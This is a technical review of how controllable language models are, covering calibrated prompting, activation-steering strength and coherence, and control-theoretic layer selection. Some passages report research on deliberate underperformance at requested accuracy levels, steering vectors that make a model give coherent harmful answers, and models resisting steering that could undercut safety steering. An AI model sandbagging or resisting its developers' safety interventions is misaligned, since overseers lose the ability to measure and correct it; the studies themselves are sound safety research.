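Success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma covered the full range of formality but fell short of full coverage when asked to write an even or an odd number. Qwen handled even and odd numbers perfectly but covered only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters. It tended to fall back on stock sentences about a quick brown fox. The settings made this task hard to pass, because the range divides into 80 bins of width 0.1 and at most 20 bins can each receive 5% of the replies, so the guarantee could not extend to all of them.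 Such a test needs p, the share of replies required in each bin, to be below 1/N, where N is the number of bins.

Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, measure and starting texts. The starting texts in the formality test were small talk unrelated to formality. A company whose customers open with angry complaints would have to draw its starting texts from those complaints. A different formality scorer could also produce a different controllable set from the same replies.

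### Coverage without calibration

Coverage measures whether a model's replies span the whole range, not whether they fall where the user asked. A model that wrote at a random level of formality, whatever the request, would have full coverage. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they asked image generators for a given colour saturation. Two of the generators covered the full range, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. A model can also usually follow requests and still lack full coverage. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as asked, but it lacked full coverage because the result depended on the starting text.

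Calibration is the match between the request and the result. Cheng and colleagues measured it with correlations and with the mean absolute error, the average distance between the requested and the produced score. In the formality test with five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. They also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples. Coverage rose all the way to the largest model, but calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. (The text of *GenCtrl* gives these conversations five turns, and a figure caption gives them one.)

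The 14-billion-parameter model still had a mean error of about 0.25. That is lower than the one third expected from replies of random formality, but about the same as answering every request with a formality of exactly 0.5. Its replies did become more formal as the requested formality increased, so much of its error probably came from using the wrong level or too narrow a range.

Correlation can be high even when a model makes much less of a change than the user requested. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) studied models tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and compared the emotion requested with the emotion in the text. For valence, meaning how positive the text is, the correlation was 0.94, but the gain, which is the slope of the achieved value against the requested one, was only 0.26. Raising the requested valence by one point therefore raised the text's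 valence by about a quarter of a point. For arousal, or how excited the text is, the gain was 0.13.

Requests on a numbered scale tend to be similarly weak. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), each step in a request such as "formality: 2/7" changed the style less than each step in a steering coefficient applied during generation, on at least 29 of 35 dimensions. However, the researchers chose the coefficient's range, and a wider range would have produced a larger change per step. The comparison therefore measures how far each control moved the text, but not how close the text came to the requested level.

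In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise 100 technical papers in N words, with N between 100 and 1,000. Within a model family, the larger models generally came closer to the requested length, and GPT-4o came closest overall. With Gemma-3 27B, asking for "exactly N words" gave markedly better results than the two other phrasings they tried. Their comparison between models uses median lengths, which give little indication of how far a single summary might stray.

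Larger models still do not follow every kind of request reliably. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) reports a test in which frontier versions of Claude and Gemini were asked to answer reasoning questions at a stated fraction of their normal accuracy. Some phrasings lowered accuracy, but prompting did not reliably produce the requested level. A model fine-tuned for the purpose came close to the targets of 80% and 60% of its normal score. This request is more unusual than asking for 300 words, because the model has to get a chosen share of questions wrong across many separate answers.

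### What else changes

A reply can have exactly the requested formality and still be twice as long as the user wanted. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that separates such side effects from errors in how much the requested attribute changes. It scores each text on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it is a vector from its current position to the desired one.

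The steering error is the distance between the desired point and the rewritten text's position. Miscalibration is the part of that error along the arrow from the original text to the desired point, divided by the arrow's length. Orthogonality is the part at right angles to the arrow, divided by the distance the text actually moved. Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 with no other change. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.8. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. The text moved a distance of 0.42, with a sideways component of 0.3, so orthogonality is 0.71.

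The benchmark has 2,048 requests, each naming three of the four attributes, such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects hardly decreased with size. Even the lowest median orthogonality of any model tested, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved slightly further off the requested direction than along it. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published results for the frontier models of 2026.

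Some of this sideways movement comes from changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. Each request names three attributes, so a model that makes a text much longer and slightly more formal also moves sideways if the user wanted it slightly longer and much more formal. Clearer evidence of side effects comes from requests about difficulty and formality alone. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request changed both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions, even though a text can be both easy to read and formal.

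Chang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the side effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to change nothing else did little. More detailed instructions brought its miscalibration down to 0.444, about the level of the 70-billion-parameter model, but left orthogonality high. Taking the best of several replies worked better. With four attempts per request, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce suitable rewrites, but rarely did. This method requires generating and scoring every attempt, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with two attributes, cut the 8-billion-parameter model's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, but mean orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The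 untrained model's orthogonality was low partly because it had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoided side effects.

### Asking for a feature instead of an amount

Prompts perform much better when the target is a feature that should appear in the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests requests at three levels of detail. A broad request might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to include the word "hooray". A language model grades each reply from 0 to 4 on the requested concept, adherence to the user's instruction, and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. On Gemma-2-9B, plain prompts averaged 3.10 and stayed near 3 at every level of detail, while the unsteered model scored 0.81. Steering vectors did much worse on exact words.

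That score would reveal a reply that became garbled or ignored the question, but not one that got its facts wrong. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of damage, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics, social bias and weaker refusal of harmful requests. They compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Their main prompting baseline placed a short steering text, written by a language model for each concept, before the user's instruction. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline without also causing more side effects overall. The ranking depends on how they averaged the different kinds of damage, so a developer who cares mostly about one of them, such as weaker refusals, would need to compare the methods on that measure alone. Prompting is also harder to adjust, because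 a developer who wants a stronger effect has to find new wording rather than increase the multiplier on a steering vector.

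## How strongly activations can be steered before the text degrades

Activation steering changes little at low strengths and produces gibberish at very high ones. To find the usable range in between, testers have to score the text at each strength for both the target trait and coherence (how fluent, sensible and relevant the text is).

### Building the vector and choosing a layer

Steering vectors are usually computed by subtracting one average activation from another. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, use a version called persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. To get a vector for a trait such as humour, they write five system prompts (standing instructions) that call for the trait and five that call for neutral replies. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, giving 100 replies per group. At a chosen layer, they average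 the activations over the tokens of each reply, and then over the replies in each group. The steering vector v is the humorous average minus the neutral one. During generation, they replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait.

The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common, such as topic and grammar, but some noise remains because the replies also differ in ways unrelated to humour. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that a vegan persona could be steered with larger coefficients before the text degraded when its vector came from more examples. But the size of the gap between the two groups barely correlated with the trait score under steering (−0.045 across the 50 behaviours they tested), so a wide gap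 did not indicate a good vector.

Some researchers instead take their steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction.

The best layer has to be found by trial. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, swept the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Honesty rose most when they steered around layer 26, and compassion at layer 29. From about layer 30, high coefficients badly damaged the coherence of the compassionate replies. The energy needed to shift an output also varies between layers, so a sweep at one fixed layer can make a good vector look weak. Bas and Novak ran this risk by steering all 50 behaviours at layer 15.

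### What a coefficient of 3 means

A coefficient has no fixed size, because its effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Suppose the activations at a layer have a mean length of 100 and the steering vector has a length of 10. A coefficient of 3 then adds a vector of length 30, or 0.3 of a typical activation. A laboratory that first rescales the vector to length 1 would report a coefficient of 30 for the same intervention. The relative strength,

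ρ = |α|·‖v‖ / mean ‖h‖,

is 0.3 in both cases.

Published coefficients come in many other units. For Herbster and colleagues, a coefficient of 1 is the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest reply, measured along the steering direction. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) applies the coefficient to vectors of length 1. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy and uses the difference without normalising its length. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) sweeps coefficients from −180 to 300 on Gemma-2-9B, a wider range than on Llama-3.1-8B. Morise warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, because the two autoencoders normalise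 activations differently.

The same coefficient can have very different effects even within one paper. Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector derived from training on secure code, using a coefficient of 3, and all 313 replies stayed coherent. When they used the same coefficient with a vector derived from training on insecure code, added at four times as many layers, only 63 replies were coherent.

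Relative strength would make such results easier to compare, but it doesn't show how many layers and tokens the vector is added to. Adding it at 16 layers disturbs the model more than adding it at one, and some experimenters steer every token while others steer only the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply. A usable report gives the relative strength, the layers and the token positions.

### Harmful and coherent at once

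Cao and colleagues' main sweep covers steering strengths from almost no effect to complete collapse. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour far outside programming. They then added the resulting change in activations to the first 16 layers of the original model and tested it on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of prompts that a safe model should refuse. A judge model scored each reply for harmfulness and coherence, and a coherence score above 50 out of 100 counted as a pass.

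At strength 1, all 313 replies were coherent but only one was also harmful. The number of replies that were both coherent and harmful rose to 27 at strength 2 and 117 (37.38%) at 2.5. It then fell to 40 at strength 3 and zero at 5, as the share of coherent replies dropped to 20.13% and then 1.28%.

Counting only harmful, coherent replies gives nearly the same result at steering strengths 1 and 5, even though the model was refusing at strength 1 and producing stray formatting marks at strength 5. The model had not become safer at strength 3 either, where 40 of the 63 coherent replies were harmful.

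The true peak may be higher than 37.38% and may lie on either side of 2.5, because the sweep tested no strengths between 2 and 2.5 or between 2.5 and 3. The results also vary between runs. With a strength of 3 at layers 22 to 25, the paper reports 33.55% in one experiment and 23.32% in another, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The threshold for harm is also low, since a reply counts as harmful if it does not refuse and scores above the minimum for either convincingness or specificity.

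Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours show how much the result depends on the target. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. In general, the trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. Average trait scores compared with plain prompting as follows:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
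|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain this by arguing that a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Curie's life. That fits the result for public figures, which also did worst in their sweep of coefficients. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because archetypes peaked higher than personality traits in the sweep.

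Steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted text. These averages cover all trials. If those trials include the largest coefficients, at which coherence approached zero, the averages understate the quality of text steered at a well-chosen strength.

A fairer comparison sets a minimum for coherence and reports the best trait score among outputs that meet it. Morise did this with a task where the model writes a question about a topic, and steering alone determines which of seven kinds of question it asks, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, with a minimum of 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and form, steering beat a prompt asking for the intended kind on five of the seven kinds. Steering can therefore outperform prompting on a narrow target with plenty of data (Morise collected at least 10,000 examples of each kind).

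### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a range in which steering gains more than it costs. Let B be the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, with B₀ its value before steering, and let r be the length of the added vector. Their first theorem gives a lower bound:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλ·r + arctanh B₀).

Δ measures how well steering separates aligned from misaligned answers at the last layer, and λ converts the length of the added vector into the size of the change at that layer. If Δλ = 1 and B₀ = −0.5, the bound rises to 0.42 at r = 1 and 0.90 at r = 2. It increases almost linearly at first and flattens as it approaches 1.

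Their second theorem limits helpfulness, which they define as the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c·(1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)].

P₀ is the probability before steering, σ measures how much random noise the vector adds to the scores of possible answers, and β and c depend on the question. If P₀ = 0.8, c = 1 and λσβ = 0.5, the limit on P is 0.78 at r = 1, 0.73 at r = 2 and 0.57 at r = 4. When r is small, doubling it makes the limit fall almost four times as far below P₀.

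The difference arises because the vector pushes consistently towards aligned answers but moves the scores of unrelated answers up or down at random. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so wrong answers that move up gain slightly more probability than those that move down lose. For small pushes, this imbalance grows with the square of the steering strength.

In tests on Llama 2 13B models from 2023, a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behaviour, for example from mostly answering harmful requests to mostly refusing them. The probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions fell only moderately. The curves had the predicted shapes, but Wolf and colleagues chose Δλ to fit them. The fitted values ran from 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements of the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theory therefore describes the shape of the trade-off better than it predicts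 the steering strength at which a given model's behaviour will change.

It is also not very informative about large strengths. The first theorem assumes that aligned and misaligned answers stay separable however long the vector is, so alignment keeps approaching its maximum. But Cao and colleagues and Bas and Novak both saw the target behaviour decline once the text broke down. Wolf and colleagues' harmlessness score would not fall in this case, because gibberish does not fulfil a harmful request. The second theorem gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, and actual helpfulness may fall much faster than that limit.

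### Why the text breaks down

During training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce. Adding a large vector moves activations outside the range that later layers were trained to handle.

Mistakes build up because the model reads its own output. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an art installation in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model endlessly continues a Joseph Conrad novella. A judge model rated 82% of passages clean when they followed ten clean passages, and 28% when they followed ten degenerate ones. A long test also needs an unsteered control, because long generation causes some degradation by itself. The judge flagged 50% of passages without steering, 44% with prompting and 65% with ordinary steering.

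Adding a vector also does two things at once. It turns the activation towards the steering direction, and it changes the activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two. They measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering direction, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. For an activation that starts at right angles, geometry gives an alignment of ρ/√(1 + ρ²) and a length of √(1 + ρ²) times the original:

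| Relative strength ρ | Alignment | Length, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.16 |

Adding a small steering vector to an activation changes almost only its direction, while adding a large one mostly increases its length. The same coefficient also affects tokens differently, because a given vector rotates a short activation more than a long one.

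Aparin and Gaintseva found that an activation's direction carries the concept in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing.

The length of the activations also affects the model's stability. Another experiment turned every activation to an alignment of 0.7 and varied only its length. At 1.2 times the original length, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was about 1.8 times lower than at the original length. Scores for the target concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

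They suggest that a strong steering component crowds out other information when the activation's length is fixed. At an alignment of 0.7, the rest of the activation shrinks to 0.71 of its former size, and the extra length brings it back to 0.86. But many models normalise the input to each layer, so the next layer receives the steering component and the rest in the same proportions either way. The extra length may instead help by making the additions of later layers relatively smaller, which would limit how far they amplify the disturbance.

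### Adding a trait, removing one, and what benchmarks miss

Izawa and colleagues used steering to add and suppress six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strong steering damaged coherence in both cases, but adding a trait did so at smaller coefficients and more abruptly. An ordinary assistant is already fairly neutral, so suppressing a trait moves its output towards text it often produces, while making it evil or chronically helpless moves its output away from such text. A coefficient limit measured while suppressing sycophancy is therefore likely to be too high for adding it.

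Standard benchmarks were poor early indicators of the collapse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined only after coherence had. The perplexity of the generated text was also an unreliable indicator. On Qwen, it worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence did not worsen equally.

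A multiple-choice question needs only a short answer, so the reply has little room to become incoherent. Izawa and colleagues may also have widened the gap by using greedy decoding for MMLU and IFEval but random sampling for the coherence test, since sampling gives a steered model more chances to pick a bad token. Their coherence score also penalises made-up facts, so when the target trait is hallucination, a lower score partly reflects successful steering.

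These findings weaken other evidence about how strongly activations can be steered safely. Wolf and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly with MMLU, and Aparin and Gaintseva relied on MMLU and perplexity. Neither measure would reliably detect the early breakdown that Izawa and colleagues saw in longer replies.

### Which remedies move the trade-off

Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring each activation to its original length after adding the vector made little difference to the results. A stricter method rotates every activation to the same alignment and keeps its length fixed. At high strengths, its perplexity was much worse than that of a method that reached the same alignment by addition and let the length increase modestly.

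Changing where the steering is applied helped more. An attention layer contains dozens of parallel units called heads, and Izawa and colleagues found three in each of their two main models that contributed most to all six traits. They steered only those heads and calculated the average trait score attainable with coherence of at least 80. For humour on Qwen, this score rose from 17.8 with ordinary steering to 60.7. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were tests that added harmful traits, where steering another location worked better. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, so finding them may take more work.

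Steering fewer tokens also reduces the damage. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random whether to steer each token. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering all of them. For emotional tone, steering 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

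These comparisons keep the strength fixed, so they don't show that skipping tokens is better than steering every token more gently. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which suggests that raising one setting can partly make up for lowering the other. Every version included norm preservation and a penalty on repetition, so random skipping alone does not account for the fluency results.

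Herbster and colleagues steer only the tokens that appear to need it. They train a classifier on honest and dishonest replies to find a boundary along the steering direction, and they leave tokens on the honest side unchanged. One method moves every other token to a fixed point on the honest side. The other reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, so tokens farther from the boundary move farther.

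The tests used Llama-3.3-70B with system prompts that told it to lie about its mistakes or to be dismissive. At their best settings, uniform and selective steering restored honesty and compassion to similar levels, with similar coherence. Part of this similarity comes from the test design, which accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a normally instructed model. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and caused the most repetition in long conversations, while the mirror method, which is selective, preserved capability best and caused the least repetition. Selective steering also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths, so it needs less exact tuning.

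How well the fixed-point method works depends on where the honesty boundary falls. On Llama, the activations for many ordinary questions lay near or below that boundary, so the method steered text that had no honesty problem and reduced the model's capability.

Adding a second vector to counteract the damage has been less successful. Wei and colleagues built one that pointed from degenerate passages towards Conrad's prose, but applying it all the time worked no better than making no correction. Detecting bad passages and regenerating them raised the share of clean continuations after contaminated text by 15 percentage points. In long runs with the largest context, rejecting flagged passages cut degeneration by a factor of two to three. But the text then followed the intended arc from calm to storm less closely, and the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79 in the standard run.

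### Models that recover while steering continues

A steered model sometimes returns to the question while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

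McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery when the model explicitly restarted its answer and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered trials contained a restart. The count excludes answers that return to the topic without an explicit restart, so it may understate how much the smaller models resist steering. The test included only one large model, and its training may matter as much as its size.

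Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text too repetitive for a correction to succeed. For the main experiment, McKenzie and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each vector so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. When they used one strength for all vectors, the recovery rate peaked at only 1.0%, because the same setting was too strong for some and too weak for others.

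The model seems to detect that it is off topic largely from the text it has already written. Without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of trials when the experimenters gave it an off-topic opening to continue, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of trials, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Staying on topic after a restart depends on more than having on-topic text to continue, because on-topic text that followed a natural restart improved the rest of the answer about twice as much as an on-topic opening of the same length supplied by the experimenters. Setting 26 internal features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features account for part of the effect.

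When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, a much larger change than the decrease caused by that intervention. The strength needed to steer a model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the vector. A test that gives each reply one overall score can miss recoveries, because it averages the failed attempt with the corrected one. Resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could also interfere with steering a developer adds for safety.

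## Where to push: the least energy that shifts an output

Experimenters usually find a good layer for a steering vector by trying many layers. If a model responds almost linearly to small pushes, they can instead calculate how much a push at each layer contributes and which combination of pushes shifts an output with the least energy. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, made this calculation for GPT-2-large, a 36-layer model from 2019, and checked it on the model.

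### Layers as time steps

Control engineers describe a dynamic system by its state and a rule that updates the state from one moment to the next. Nettasinghe and Joseph treat each layer as a moment in time. Their state is the activation of the prompt's last token, and they hold the activations of all earlier tokens fixed.

Each layer is nonlinear, but it is approximately linear for small changes to the activations that a particular prompt produces. If a small change δx enters layer k, the change that leaves it is roughly A_k·δx. The matrix A_k, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. Multiplying the Jacobians of all later layers gives a matrix that approximates how a small push changes the final activation.

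Nettasinghe and Joseph reduce each Jacobian in GPT-2-large from 1,280 rows and columns to 32. One of the 32 directions they keep is the steering direction between two classes of prompts, such as toxic and harmless comments. The other 31 are directions into which the layers tend to carry a push along the steering direction. The output y is the final activation's component along the last layer's steering direction. The gain h_k is the change in y per unit of push at layer k, so with a gain of 4, a push of 0.1 raises y by 0.4.

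The predicted gains were tested on new prompts by pushing the full model by 0.1 in both directions at each layer and measuring the change in y. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.99 or higher on every task shown, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. No single layer was best for every task. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layer, while on others it was high across a broad band of middle and late layers.

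### The cheapest combination of pushes

Let u be the list of pushes, one per layer, and h the list of gains. The total shift is Δy = h·u, the sum of each push times its gain, and the energy is ‖u‖², the sum of the squared pushes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (h·u)² ≤ ‖h‖²·‖u‖², so the energy is at least Δy²/‖h‖². The two sides are equal only when u is proportional to h, which gives the cheapest input:

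u = Δy·h / ‖h‖², with energy Δy² / ‖h‖².

Each layer therefore gets a push in proportion to its gain. With three layers, gains of 1, 2 and 4, and a target shift of 1, ‖h‖² is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21:

| Where to push | Pushes | Energy | Relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to gain | 1/21, 2/21, 4/21 | 1/21 | 1 |
| Equally at every layer | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 3/49 | 1.29 |
| Strongest layer only | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/16 | 1.31 |
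| Weakest layer only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 21 |

All four options take about the same amount of computation, and "energy" here does not refer to electricity. The push at the weakest layer is about 4.6 times as long as the optimal push.

### From one output to the whole state

The quantity ‖h‖² is the simplest case of the controllability Gramian, the matrix that records how cheaply inputs can move a system in each direction. If a unit push at layer k changes the final state by the vector r_k, the Gramian is

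W = Σ r_k r_kᵀ.

The least energy that shifts the final state by z is zᵀW⁻¹z. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) applies this expression to networks in general. If the state consists of two numbers and W is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01, moving the first number by 1 takes at least 0.25 units of energy, while moving the second by 1 takes at least 100.

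An output such as y measures the state along one direction c. A unit push at layer k moves y by the gain h_k = cᵀr_k. For y alone, the Gramian therefore reduces to cᵀWc = Σ h_k² = ‖h‖², and the least energy is again Δy²/‖h‖².

Shifting one output is far easier than setting the whole final activation. GPT-2-large has 36 layers, so one push per layer can move its final activation in at most 36 independent directions out of 1,280. W therefore has no inverse, and most final activations can't be reached in the linear approximation. The calculation also doesn't limit how the lowest-energy push changes the rest of the activation, which may carry the topic or grammar of the text.

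### What the calculation saved on GPT-2-large

Nettasinghe and Joseph set target shifts in y of 0.05 to 0.2. For each way of distributing the pushes across layers, they raised the overall strength in the full model until y shifted by the target amount. Pushing in proportion to the predicted gains took the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task. Equal pushes at all layers usually took two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much. Pushing at a single early or randomly chosen layer often took even more.

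Equal pushes at every layer take 1 + (s/m)² times the least energy, where m is the mean of the gains and s their standard deviation. A ratio of two to five therefore implies very uneven gains, with a standard deviation one to two times the mean. For a push at a single layer, the ratio is ‖h‖² divided by that layer's squared gain. A ratio of ten for the last layer means that it supplies a tenth of ‖h‖². That is well above the average share of 1/36, but putting the whole push there still takes ten times the least energy.

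Uniform steering is still common. For example, *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights the examples used to build a steering vector, applies the same strength to all layers except the first and last. It leaves varying the strength by layer to future work.

The energy savings on GPT-2-large may not carry over to steering that visibly changes a reply. The experiment measured y inside the model, and a shift of 0.2 might not change any words. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate for larger shifts. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) calculated Gramians for toy networks of a few neurons and found that the networks became harder to control where the neurons' responses flattened out. The function y = tanh(u) flattens in this way as u moves away from zero. Its gain at zero is 1, so the formula gives an energy of 0.04 for a shift of 0.2, close to the true value of 0.041.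 For a shift of 0.9, the formula gives 0.81, but the true energy is 2.17, and no input can produce a shift of 1.

The energy measure also has no term for coherence, which strong steering destroys. It treats a push of a given length the same at every layer, even though activation lengths can differ greatly between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. If the activations in the three-layer example had lengths of 1, 2 and 4, and each push were measured relative to those lengths, the gains would become 1, 4 and 16. Pushing only at the last layer would then use 1.07 times the minimum energy instead of 1.31 times. But measuring pushes this way still doesn't account for lost coherence. In *Look Before You Steer*, the force applied grew with the activation length, and coherence collapsed at layer 24.

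Evidence from generated text does support choosing the layer carefully. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, at earlier layers to test how easily a concept could be read off there. In a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering changed the completions at the layer chosen using this test but had no effect at the middle layer, the usual default. The test predicts where steering works, but not the least energy it needs.

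### Larger models are more predictable, not necessarily cheaper

With 32 dimensions, the predictions improved with model size. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. This doesn't show that larger models need less energy to steer, because the correlation measures only how well the predictions ranked the gains.

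However, correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gains. One model might have gains of 1, 2 and 4, and another 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Perfect predictions would give a correlation of 1 for both, but the second model would need 100 times the energy for the same shift. Nettasinghe and Joseph present their finding as a result about predictability and report energies only for GPT-2-large.

For the same reason, the predicted energy can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If every predicted gain were twice the true one, the correlation would still be perfect and the pushes still in the right proportions, but the predicted energy would be a quarter of the true minimum. The reported energies don't have this error because the strength was raised until the full model reached the target.

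However, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering vectors had less effect in larger models. On its fitted curve, the peak effect falls from about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. The curve has three constants and the study covers only three models, so the curve's exact shape means little. The effect could also decline if the vectors were shorter relative to the larger models' activations.

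### Correcting the push along the way

A schedule calculated in advance cannot respond if an activation drifts off course. Feedback control measures the remaining gap to a target and adjusts the push to match. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that common steering methods amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current gap. Proportional control leaves an error when something keeps pushing the other way. For example, if each correction halves the gap and the next layer then adds 1 to it, the gap settles at 2.

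Nguyen and colleagues remedy this with PID control, a standard industrial method that adds two terms to proportional control. The integral term adds up past gaps, so the correction keeps growing until the gap closes, and the derivative term damps the resulting overshoot. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control left a lasting gap between the average activations, while PID control brought it close to zero. But they calculate the corrections in advance from average activations, so the method does not respond to the particular reply the model is writing.

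Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, combine live feedback with planning. They use the linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of the squared gap to the target and the squared push, added up over the layers. In the simplest case, one push u acts on a gap e, and the regulator minimises q(e − u)² + r·u², where q and r are the weights. The solution is u = e·q/(q + r), so equal weights close half the gap and a larger r gives a smaller push. Nettasinghe and Joseph fix the shift and minimise the energy, whereas Skifstad and colleagues trade the size of the shift against its energy, using weights they choose by tuning.

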